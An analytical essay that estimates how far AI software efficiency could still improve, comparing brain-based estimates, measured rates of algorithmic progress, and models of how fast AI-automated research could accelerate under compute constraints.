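*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports tests on eight hand-raised ravens, adapted from those Herrmann's team gave to apes and toddlers. By four months old, the ravens did about as well as adult apes on tasks about quantities, causes and other individuals, though not on spatial tasks. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the counterpart of our cortex, while a chimpanzee's cortex has roughly 6 billion. Taken at face value, the ravens needed a fifth as many neurons. This fivefold difference (0.7 OOMs) is near the bottom of the 3- to 30-fold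 range for fundamental improvements.

The comparison could mislead in either direction. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* warns that many abilities of crows and their relatives might be specialized adaptations, since researchers have often tested each species on what it does best, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows. But *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* notes that birds lack pyramidal neurons, whose long fibres connect distant parts of the cortex, and so might need more neurons for the same computation. If so, their performance is more impressive than their neuron count suggests.

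Bird and mammal brains may also be less different than they look. A bird's pallium has clusters of neurons where a mammal's cortex has layers, but *NSF Workshop Report* describes evidence of similar columns of circuits in parts of both. The same good arrangement may have evolved twice, which would leave less room to improve it. Birds and mammals could also have inherited the basic circuit from a common ancestor, in which case the similarity would be little evidence of how good the circuit is.

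### Communication between copies

People share what they know through language, which is slow. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages conveyed about 39 bits per second. Copies of an AI system could exchange their internal activity directly. GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers, which take up about 200,000 bits at the usual precision, or about as many bits as 84 minutes of speech conveys. Much of that would be redundant, so the difference in useful information is smaller.

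This factor doesn't fit well with the others, because it concerns what a large team can achieve, while the estimate compares one person's learning with one training run. Developers also already use part of the advantage, since many chips in a large training run process different examples at the same time and combine the results into one set of parameters. Better communication may help a company with thousands of AI researchers a lot, but it probably doesn't belong in an estimate of training efficiency.

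### Multiplying the seven factors

The table lists all seven factors. The last column shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the total, assuming the errors are independent and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of improvement | Factor | OOMs | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting undertraining | 10–100,000 | 1–5 | 66% |
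| More time on relevant material | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | 1% |
| Better material | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 | 17% |
| Escaping physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 | 10% |
| Extending human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | 1% |
| Fundamental improvements | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 | 4% |
| Better communication | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | 1% |
| All seven | 7,290 to 9 × 10¹³ | 3.9–14 | 100% |

Davidson and Houlden first gave the upper total as 12 OOMs. Lukas Finnveden pointed out on LessWrong that the high ends add up to 14, and Davidson corrected the sum. An early version of Forethought's note, from February 2025, used 4 to 12 OOMs for this gap, which gave a total of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13. The 13 OOMs in the LessWrong argument about evolution probably came from that midpoint.

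The paper lowers the upper end of its estimate from 14 to 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Overlap is a good reason to lower the estimate, but it would affect the low end too. Reducing both ends in the same proportion would give about 2.9 to 10 OOMs instead of 4 to 10.

If the errors are independent, the total before the cutoff is applied is centered on 8.9 OOMs, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOMs. A uniform range of width w has a variance of w²/12, so undertraining, with a width of 4, contributes 1.33 of the total variance of 2.01. The total has a 90% chance of being between 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs, and about a 24% chance of being above the cutoff of 10.

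Undertraining therefore matters more than the other six factors combined. Leaving it out reduces the range to about 3 to 9 OOMs, with a middle of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If we instead use the 0 to 3 OOMs suggested earlier for undertraining, and a factor of 3 to 30 for better material, the middle is 6.9. This is close to the midpoint of the published range of 4 to 10 OOMs, though for different reasons.

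The shares of variance depend on how wide Davidson and Houlden made each range, and a narrow range doesn't always mean good evidence. Fundamental improvements contribute only 4% because their range stops at 30. If it ran from 3 to 3 million, they would contribute about 61%, and the middle of the total would rise to 11.4 OOMs.

The low ends deserve as much suspicion. Six of the seven factors start at 3, and those six low ends together contribute 2.9 of the 3.9 OOMs at the bottom of the combined range. The evidence doesn't show that every one of these changes would help at least threefold. If each of the six might give no gain, the combined range would start at 1 OOM and its midpoint would fall to 7.5 OOMs.

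### If the errors go together

The seven guesses are unlikely to be independent. Davidson gathered them himself, and someone too optimistic about one way of improving on the brain may be too optimistic about the others. Several factors also depend on how good the brain's learning algorithm is, which is unknown. If it is excellent, people are less undertrained, local learning is only a small disadvantage, and there is less room for fundamental improvements.

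Such correlations leave the middle at 8.9 OOMs but widen the range. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 2.3. If all seven errors were perfectly correlated, it would be 2.9, and every total from 3.9 to 14 would be equally likely. The chance of more than 10 OOMs would then be 39%. The paper treats all totals as equally likely after its cut, which is therefore easier to justify if the errors are strongly correlated.

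### Whether anything limits the guesses

The commenter who asked why fundamental improvements could not be worth a factor of 3 million made the same complaint about better material, and found nothing in the paper to rule out far larger numbers for either. Known physical limits do little to narrow the range, since they apply to hardware. The commenter also worried that the paper's simulations and equations would make readers overestimate the evidence behind the forecast.

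Davidson explained that the item for fundamental improvements was a catch-all for everything not listed elsewhere. He added it after a reviewer pointed out that such improvements might exist, since leaving it out would have made the total too low. Several of the other numbers were guesses from his interviews, but he maintained that the paper contained some evidence about the limit. Readers can see roughly where some of the numbers come from, such as those for undertraining and human variation, and 10 OOMs is a lot compared with past gains in machine learning. He conceded that the paper would do little to persuade someone who already thought one factor was enormous. The paper now includes a warning that the gains from physical constraints and fundamental improvements could plausibly exceed its upper estimates.

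Finnveden did not find even 14 OOMs so extreme as a limit on what technology could ever achieve. He noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, so he compared the brain's energy use with the physical limit instead. By his estimate, a brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, almost 6 OOMs less than Landauer's principle would allow if each operation erased around ten bits. This shows that an evolved organ can be nearly a million times short of a physical limit, though it is not direct evidence about learning.

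Davidson also tried raising the cutoff from 10 to 16 OOMs, which mainly affected the most extreme forecasts. The chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose from around 15% to around 25%.

Downward gains have a firmer limit than the commenter allowed. Reducing the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime by 10 OOMs leaves 10¹⁴, which an RTX 4090 can perform in just over a second. By Chinchilla's rule, that is enough to train a network with about 900,000 parameters, which would take up less than 2 megabytes, too little to hold an expert's knowledge. Davidson and Houlden similarly argue that nobody could train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses in a single pass through its network, so they present the 4 to 10 OOMs as an upward gain.

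## What measured software progress implies about the room left

Besides comparing AI with the brain, we can judge how much better software could get by measuring how quickly training has become more efficient and asking how long that could continue. This avoids guesses about synapses and school lessons, but published estimates of the rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

### How to estimate a rate

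*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a single scale to 1,324 test scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No single benchmark stays useful for many years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly everything right. The scale gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores about 50% on a benchmark when the two numbers are equal. GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

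To separate software from computation, they assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation in FLOP, k is how much capability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k by comparing large and small models within three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), since models in one family share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.39 units. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain follows in two steps:

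- for the same capability, ln F falls by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77
- F therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or 5.9

Training efficiency thus improved about sixfold a year, but the estimate ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from 12 models made by one company. The LLaMA 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k raises the estimated gain in two ways. When computation adds less capability, software must account for more of the observed improvement, and matching each unit of that improvement would take more computation.

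A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less computation, and draw a line through them. This needs fewer assumptions but can give badly wrong estimates when there are few models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

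### Why the rates differ

An older and better-known estimate is that software becomes about three times as efficient each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the Chinchilla formula and treated each year of progress as if it had made every network and training set larger by a fixed percentage. Their fit to models from 2012 to 2023 implies that software became about 22,000 times as efficient over that period. The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, but those with the most computation may also have the best software, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

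At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), estimates gains of 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. "Catch-up" progress means reaching a level that another developer has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because a developer can train on the earlier model's outputs. The estimate also includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model, while the threefold figure covers only the initial training on text.

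The arrival of reasoning models explains part of the difference. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that this change was equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training computation on some tests. Over two years, a single tenfold gain is enough to triple the yearly rate, which would raise it from 6 to 19. The gain is real software progress, but it may not recur every two years. Reasoning models also use much more computation when they answer, which isn't counted as training computation. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's post, one reader found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall reasonable as a measure of benchmark scores but still thought it overstated catch-up progress, partly because developers of later models had probably optimized more for the benchmarks.

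The measured rate of progress also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made the algorithms look less important, since early networks could have reached it with a little more computation. Early networks might not have reached a much harder target at any affordable scale, and better algorithms would then seem to explain nearly all the progress. Later work on image recognition gives a rate of 0.4 OOMs (2.5-fold) a year, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses as its baseline.

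### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Sorting a list shows how one invention can look like years of steady progress. A naive method compares every item with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 items. Merge sort, invented in 1945, takes about 10,000. That makes it 100 times as efficient for 1,000 items, and 50,000 times for a million. Someone who sorted longer lists every year and compared the two methods would measure a rapidly growing gain, even though nobody had improved merge sort.

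Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the activation function, normalization or optimizer, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the modern components saved less than half the computation. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain at this small scale.

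They then trained LSTMs of different sizes, up to about 20 million parameters, and Transformers of up to about 29 million. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale. In the paper's current version, it is 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. The scaling lines for a modern Transformer and one without the improvements made after 2017 had nearly the same slope, so those improvements did not become more valuable with scale.

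Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain since 2012 of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Moving from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's accounts for another 3.7-fold, because Kaplan's advice wastes more computation as budgets grow. These two changes make up 88% of the total, measured in OOMs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions would have given only about a 20-fold gain over the whole period.

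The totals are uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's account of the work gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, while the paper's current version gives a sixth of that at a somewhat smaller compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on how LSTMs scale, and better-tuned LSTMs might have performed better. Still, the two changes made up most of the gain even when the researchers raised or lowered the difference in slope by 25%.

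*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago study that came to a similar conclusion by a different method. The team reviewed successive GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models and sorted their improvements into those that help in training runs of any size and those that help only in large ones. They then tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements of the first kind together gave a 3.5-fold gain, while published estimates for improvements of the second kind are 10- to 50-fold or more.

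This is weaker evidence than Gundlach's. A test at one size can't show how a gain changes with size, so the classification depends mainly on the literature. One of the three improvements, FlashAttention, makes chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, so it isn't clear what the 3.5 measures. Josephson also says that nearly all the large-scale improvements the team found were the Transformer or derived from it. Both studies therefore rely heavily on a single invention, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

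Even if the measured rates of past software progress are accurate, they probably overstate how fast software would improve if hardware stopped growing, because they were measured while training runs were growing about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept using the same kind of Transformer and only made it bigger each year, its measured advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a simpler Transformer would stay at twofold. With a fixed stock of chips, that 63% annual growth would disappear.

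The measured gains do not overstate how far software could improve. A developer who already had 10²² FLOP to spend in 2012 could have gained the full 3,360-fold from these inventions without buying another chip. Davidson and Houlden start from a 10²⁸ FLOP run, where a new design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM might be worth several orders of magnitude at once. It would be hard to recognise because it might look ordinary, or even worse than the Transformer, in small tests. Davidson has replied to the Chicago study that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though there are fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson thinks this overlooks how large "small" experiments at leading laboratories have become, since they often use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

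### How much of the progress is better data

None of these experiments varied the training text. Patel and Han (2026) varied both the text and the model recipe in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, trained models on every combination of the seven recipes and seven collections, and compared them on ten fairly easy question-answering tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while moving from the GPT-2 recipe to the 2025 OLMo 2 recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

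The earliest collection was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest comes from a far larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise text that improves models. Small models probably benefit most from such filtering because they have little capacity to waste. A very large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and filtering too strictly would force developers to train on the remaining text many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison that also suggests a smaller effect. At 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another.

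*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by Byrnes, checks the long-run trend against nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took about $43,000 of computing. Byrnes roughly attributes this 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), more efficient use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 2 orders of magnitude, in seven years. A threefold gain each year would have made it more than 2,000-fold.

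Some of these sources of progress eventually run out. A program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, and storing a parameter takes at least one bit. Filtering is limited too, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and removing parts of a fixed stock of text can improve it only so much. Developers can add to that stock by paying experts to write new text or having AI systems generate it, but neither experiment measured how much progress this could bring. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid software progress but not stop it.

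The table shows what each rate would add up to if it continued for ten years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text, 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 2 OOMs |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly algorithms, 2012–2023, at growing budgets | 2.1-fold | 3.2 OOMs |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.8 OOMs |
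| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 7.7 OOMs |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 10 OOMs |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 12–18 OOMs |

The two lowest rates come from controlled experiments, and the others come from comparing finished models. Experiments miss whatever the researchers did not test, such as post-training and laboratories' private data. Comparisons of finished models can overstate software's contribution, because some of the improvement may come from larger training runs or from preparing for the tests. The true rate for all training is therefore probably somewhere in between, and Epoch AI's 80% range of 2 to 50 seems about as narrow as the evidence allows.

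### Gains that overlap

Davidson and Houlden's method multiplies separate improvements together, but in the experiments the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. Gundlach's individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. For Patel and Han, the gains from data and recipes multiply to 44-fold, while their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to 15-fold over six years. Measured in orders of magnitude, the combined gain was 67% of the sum of the individual gains for Gundlach and 71% for Patel and Han.

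If the seven improvements on human learning overlapped as much, the middle of their combined range would fall from 8.9 orders of magnitude to about 6. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range by about the same proportion, from 14 to 10. The agreement is partly luck, because changes to small language models are only loosely comparable to better schooling or faster neurons.

### Whether 6 to 16 OOMs is too much

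The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden therefore doubted that the total gain from software could be so large, until Finnveden replied that gains from reaching the same capability with less computation should run out sooner than gains from getting more capability out of the same computation.

The nanochat result somewhat supports that reply. The fall that Epoch AI measured took three years, while Byrnes's breakdown gives about the same total after seven years. The two estimates used different tests, and the breakdown is a guess, but there is little sign that the early pace continued. Models as weak as GPT-2 may already be fairly close to the minimum size and training needed to reach that level. They are also so small that inventions that mainly help large training runs do little for them.

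Ho and colleagues measured upward gains by grouping models into 19 budgets of training computation, from about 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and tracking how much capability rose at each. The median rise was 0.4 units a year. With k at 0.168, the old software would have needed 11 times as much computation to match one year's median rise. When they held capability fixed, the computation needed fell by a median of about 10-fold a year.

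Upward and downward gains have therefore been about equally fast, as parallel lines on the earlier graph would imply. I would not rely on this much, since the upward figures range from 0.1 to 1.6 units and some budgets had only three or four models. But nothing in these data suggests that a much larger upward gain has gone unnoticed. Nobody has measured a gain of 6 OOMs in either direction. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b gave at most 3.5 OOMs in five years. The largest total from any of the studies is a 22,000-fold gain (4.3 OOMs) since 2012, which comes from a statistical model with disputed assumptions.

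This is weaker evidence against a high ceiling than it sounds, because the modern field is young. The largest gain so far depends on how long people have been working as well as on how much there was to find. One way to see how little it says is to suppose that we are equally likely to be at any point along the whole course of progress, measured in OOMs. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same reasoning in 1993 to estimate how long things last. If G OOMs have already happened, the chance of at least R more is

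G / (G + R)

If software has improved by 2 OOMs so far, the chance of at least 6 more is 25%, and the chance of at least 11 more is 15%. If it has improved by 4.3, these chances rise to 42% and 28%. The rule's median estimate is always that as much progress remains as has already happened, which here is 2 to 4 OOMs. That is below Davidson and Houlden's range, but the rule still gives a substantial chance that they are right. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from the first neural networks in the 1950s would increase both G and the estimated room left.

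### What happened in other technologies

In Finnveden's example, the cost of a transistor fell by 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, or 1.7-fold a year. That is slower than most estimates for AI software, but it continued for 36 years. This was a downward gain (the same switch for less money), so downward gains do not always run out early. At a steady pace, the cost would have fallen by 2 OOMs by 1978. It would have been wrong to call another 6 implausible then on the grounds that nobody had seen so large a gain. Gott's rule would have given a 25% chance of at least 6 more.

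Finnveden admitted that he had picked a favourable case. DNA sequencing is another. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing one human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, or just over 5 OOMs. Engines are an unfavourable case. The steam engines of the early 1700s turned roughly 1% of their fuel's energy into work, and the best gas power stations now convert a little over 60%, a gain of less than 2 OOMs in three centuries. The gain could never have exceeded 2 OOMs, because no engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into work.

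Later engine builders could calculate the limit on their engines, and chip designers at least knew the size of an atom. For software, such limits are known only for certain well-defined problems. For example, mathematicians have proved that no method of sorting by comparing items can do substantially better than merge sort on a long list, but no one has a comparable proof for learning from text or experience.

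A slowdown would be the usual sign of a ceiling, but the history of other algorithms shows that slowdowns are hard to interpret. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traces many families of algorithms, each consisting of the different methods for one problem. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known, and both rates fell in later decades. Some algorithms may have become as good as theory allows, or the remaining improvements may have been harder to find. Progress in AI software could also slow for another reason. If many gains appear only as training runs grow, progress could slow when growth in the supply of chips slows, even if most of the possible software improvements haven't been made.

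## What the remaining gains would mean for AI capabilities

Even if software progress slowed long before reaching its limits, AI systems could still become far more capable than people, depending on how much each order of magnitude (OOM) of progress improves them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that, once systems match top human experts, each OOM would give a developer roughly three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. A programmer who rose from 2,000th best in the world to 100th would rank 20 times higher. Past first place, the ranking is against a larger hypothetical population, so a system ranking ten times higher than first would match the best person on ten Earths.

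### Six orders of magnitude, and more

Greenblatt works through the case of 6 OOMs, his median guess for the first year after AI fully takes over AI research. Raising each factor to the sixth power gives:

- copies: 3⁶ = 729 times as many
- speed: 1.25⁶ = 3.8 times as fast
- rank: 20⁶ = 64 million times higher

Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the world's tenth-best AI researcher. Together they do the work of a million people. After six orders of magnitude of gains, there would be about 15 million copies working at 190 times human speed, doing the work of 2.8 billion people (he rounds up and gets 4 billion). Each would be as good at AI research as the best person among the combined populations of about six million Earths.

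He prefers to measure ability in standard deviations within a profession, and estimates that each OOM adds about 1.2. The best person in a profession of 2 million is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so 6 OOMs, or about 7 standard deviations, would add more than the gap between the median member and the best.

The table extends this conversion to Davidson and Houlden's range for the total room. The last column is based on their assumption that an expert-level AI working at human speed initially needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

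| Software gain | Copies | Speed | Ability, in standard deviations | FLOP per second for one worker at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 27 times | 2 times | +3.6 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 6 OOMs | 730 times | 3.8 times | +7.2 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 11 OOMs | 180,000 times | 12 times | +13 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 16 OOMs | 43 million times | 36 times | +19 | 7 × 10⁵ |

The bottom row can't be right, because it implies that a worker far better than any human expert could run on less than a millionth of the computing power of a phone's graphics chip. A capable system has a minimum size, so the compute needed for each copy must stop falling at some point, and developers would have to use later gains to make systems more capable instead. The conversion is more believable for the first few orders of magnitude.

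### Whether ability keeps paying off above human level

Greenblatt bases his 1.2 standard deviations partly on exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored about 1 standard deviation above GPT-3.5 and had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. The steps from OpenAI's o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each brought a similar improvement in competition mathematics and programming. In these comparisons, however, the whole gain went into making the system more capable, while the conversion also includes three times as many copies. That seems generous unless the software for running models improves as well.

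The link between brain volume and IQ described earlier gives a higher figure. It is about 26 IQ points per doubling of volume, or nearly 6 standard deviations per OOM. However, the link describes differences within the human range, and the conversion assumes that ability keeps rising at the same rate above that range.

The effect of the remaining gains also depends on how much the extra ability speeds up research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Greenblatt puts that gap at about 3 standard deviations, so 6 OOMs would add 2.4 more gaps of the same size. If each of them also multiplied the pace by six, the extra ability would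 speed up research 74-fold. If each gap's multiplier were only the square root of the previous one's, the speedup would be about 4-fold, and further ability could never raise it above 6-fold. We can't tell from the human data which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Go provides some evidence for high returns. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program anyone could train with 10²⁵ FLOP would easily beat the best player on a billion Earths, although it would be only 3 to 8 orders of magnitude past the point where programs first beat the human champion. But Go may be unusual, because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result.

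Few professions offer very clear feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think AI could accelerate in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimizing code, while improving slowly elsewhere. An order-of-magnitude gain from software might then raise ability by several human standard deviations in programming but very little in running a hospital. Greenblatt thinks it is plausible that returns diminish sharply just above the human range.

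### How much of the room progress would use

A high ceiling helps only if research can get near it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden describe this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also means a larger research workforce. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the effort needed for the next improvement, and progress accelerates. Progress slows if r is below 1 and continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1.

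In their model, r = λα/β. The share of research input that comes from thinking, rather than from computation for experiments, is α, which they put at 0.5. The loss from having many researchers duplicate each other's work appears in λ (0.6), and β (0.25) reflects how much harder improvements become to find. These values give r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. Each doubling of software then changes the time needed for the next one by a factor of

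2^(λα(1/r − 1)) = 2^(−0.05) = 0.97

so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. This is a very mild acceleration, and it doesn't last. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls in a straight line, measured in doublings, from its starting value to zero at the limit. From 1.2 it passes 1 after a sixth of the distance. With 11 OOMs of room, progress stops accelerating after less than 2.

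The table applies their equations to several distances, using their median for every other input. They treat each OOM as one year of AI progress at recent rates, and assume that research becomes eight times as fast when AI takes it over. The last row shows the top of the range if the allowance for improving on human learning is 16 OOMs instead of 10.

| Distance to the limit | Acceleration ends after | Fastest pace, compared with the start | Progress in the first year |
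|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1.0 OOMs | 1.2 times | 3.3 years |
| 11 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | 1.3 times | 4.4 years |
| 16 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 1.5 times | 5.1 years |
| 22 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 1.7 times | 5.9 years |

Software supplies half of recent progress and would be moving eight times as fast, so the initial speed-up would give 4 years of progress even without further acceleration. Nearly quadrupling the distance to the limit adds only 2.6 years. In the 11-OOM case, the second year adds about 1.4 years of progress, and almost half the distance to the limit remains at the end of that year.

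The assumption that r falls in a straight line matters more than where the limit is. If r stayed at 1.2 until software had almost reached its limit, the same model would use all 11 OOMs in about ten and a half months. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until the last OOM, or they might collapse early because the remaining improvements need experiments too large for the available chips.

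Their published results come from drawing each parameter at random from its range many times. They find a 57% chance of fitting at least 3 years of progress into one year, and an 18% chance of fitting in at least 10. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are 41% and 12%. In a variant that starts from today's AI, with r at a median of 1.7 and 3 more orders of magnitude of room, the one-year chances are 59% and 32%. By Greenblatt's conversion, 3 years of progress would mean 27 times as many copies, twice the speed and 3.6 standard deviations of ability.

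This explains why Davidson's test of a higher ceiling mainly affected the most extreme forecasts, which come from high values of r. If r starts at 3.6, the top of the range, it stays above 1 for 72% of the distance to the ceiling. The model then covers more than nine-tenths of an 11-OOM gap in about three months. In that case the ceiling is the main limit on further progress, so raising it makes a large difference.

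The median of 1.2 depends on many adjustments. Epoch AI's data on image recognition give 1.4. Davidson and Houlden double this because more efficient training also makes systems more capable, then raise it to 4 to allow for post-training. They lower it to 3 because computation for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger hardware to invent new methods for. They then reduce it to 1.2 because software will have moved closer to its limits by 2030.

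That last step assumes the limit is about 10 OOMs away. If it were 5 OOMs away, the same reasoning would give an r of about 0.7, and progress would slow from the beginning. A closer limit would therefore reduce progress more than the simulation shows, because the simulation samples r and the distance to the limit separately.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed it. But these estimates count all research effort, including computation. If thinking accounted for only a third of that effort, the relevant value on fixed hardware would be 0.4 to 0.6.

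### Experiments still need chips

Researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works, so with a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs.

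Davidson makes the objection precise with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computation and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace computation. When ρ is zero, more labour always helps, but by less and less. If ρ is negative, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers there are.

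The table shows how many times faster progress would be. The 900-fold increase in labour comes from Davidson and Houlden, who assume that when AI takes over, 30 AIs thinking 30 times as fast replace each human researcher. The larger figure adds 6 OOMs by Greenblatt's conversion, counting only copies and speed.

| ρ | 900 times the labour | 2.5 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
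| 0 | 30 | 1,600 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 17 | 130 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 25 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Estimates for ordinary industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and one for American manufacturing is close to −0.4. At that value, progress could never reach six times today's pace.

Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. The industrial estimates come from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to machinery, and from hiring more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms also let AI researchers run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Davidson argues that progress doesn't depend only on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, as a sceptic might claim. Those runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet progress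 did not slow.

He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and in 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance of gaining at least 5 OOMs in under a year without more hardware. His reply about the past decade is good, but his range for ρ still covers most of the disagreement. At −0.2, a 900-fold increase in labour would bring progress to a third of its maximum speed, after which it could only triple.

He has since described a more serious form of the problem. Some innovations help mainly in larger training runs, and he thinks algorithms might improve only half as fast if those runs stopped growing. In a September 2026 analysis for Forethought, he says this would halve r and could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. Halving the median estimate of 1.2 gives 0.6, at which progress slows from the start. But that estimate already includes a reduction for fixed hardware, so halving it might count part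 of the effect twice.

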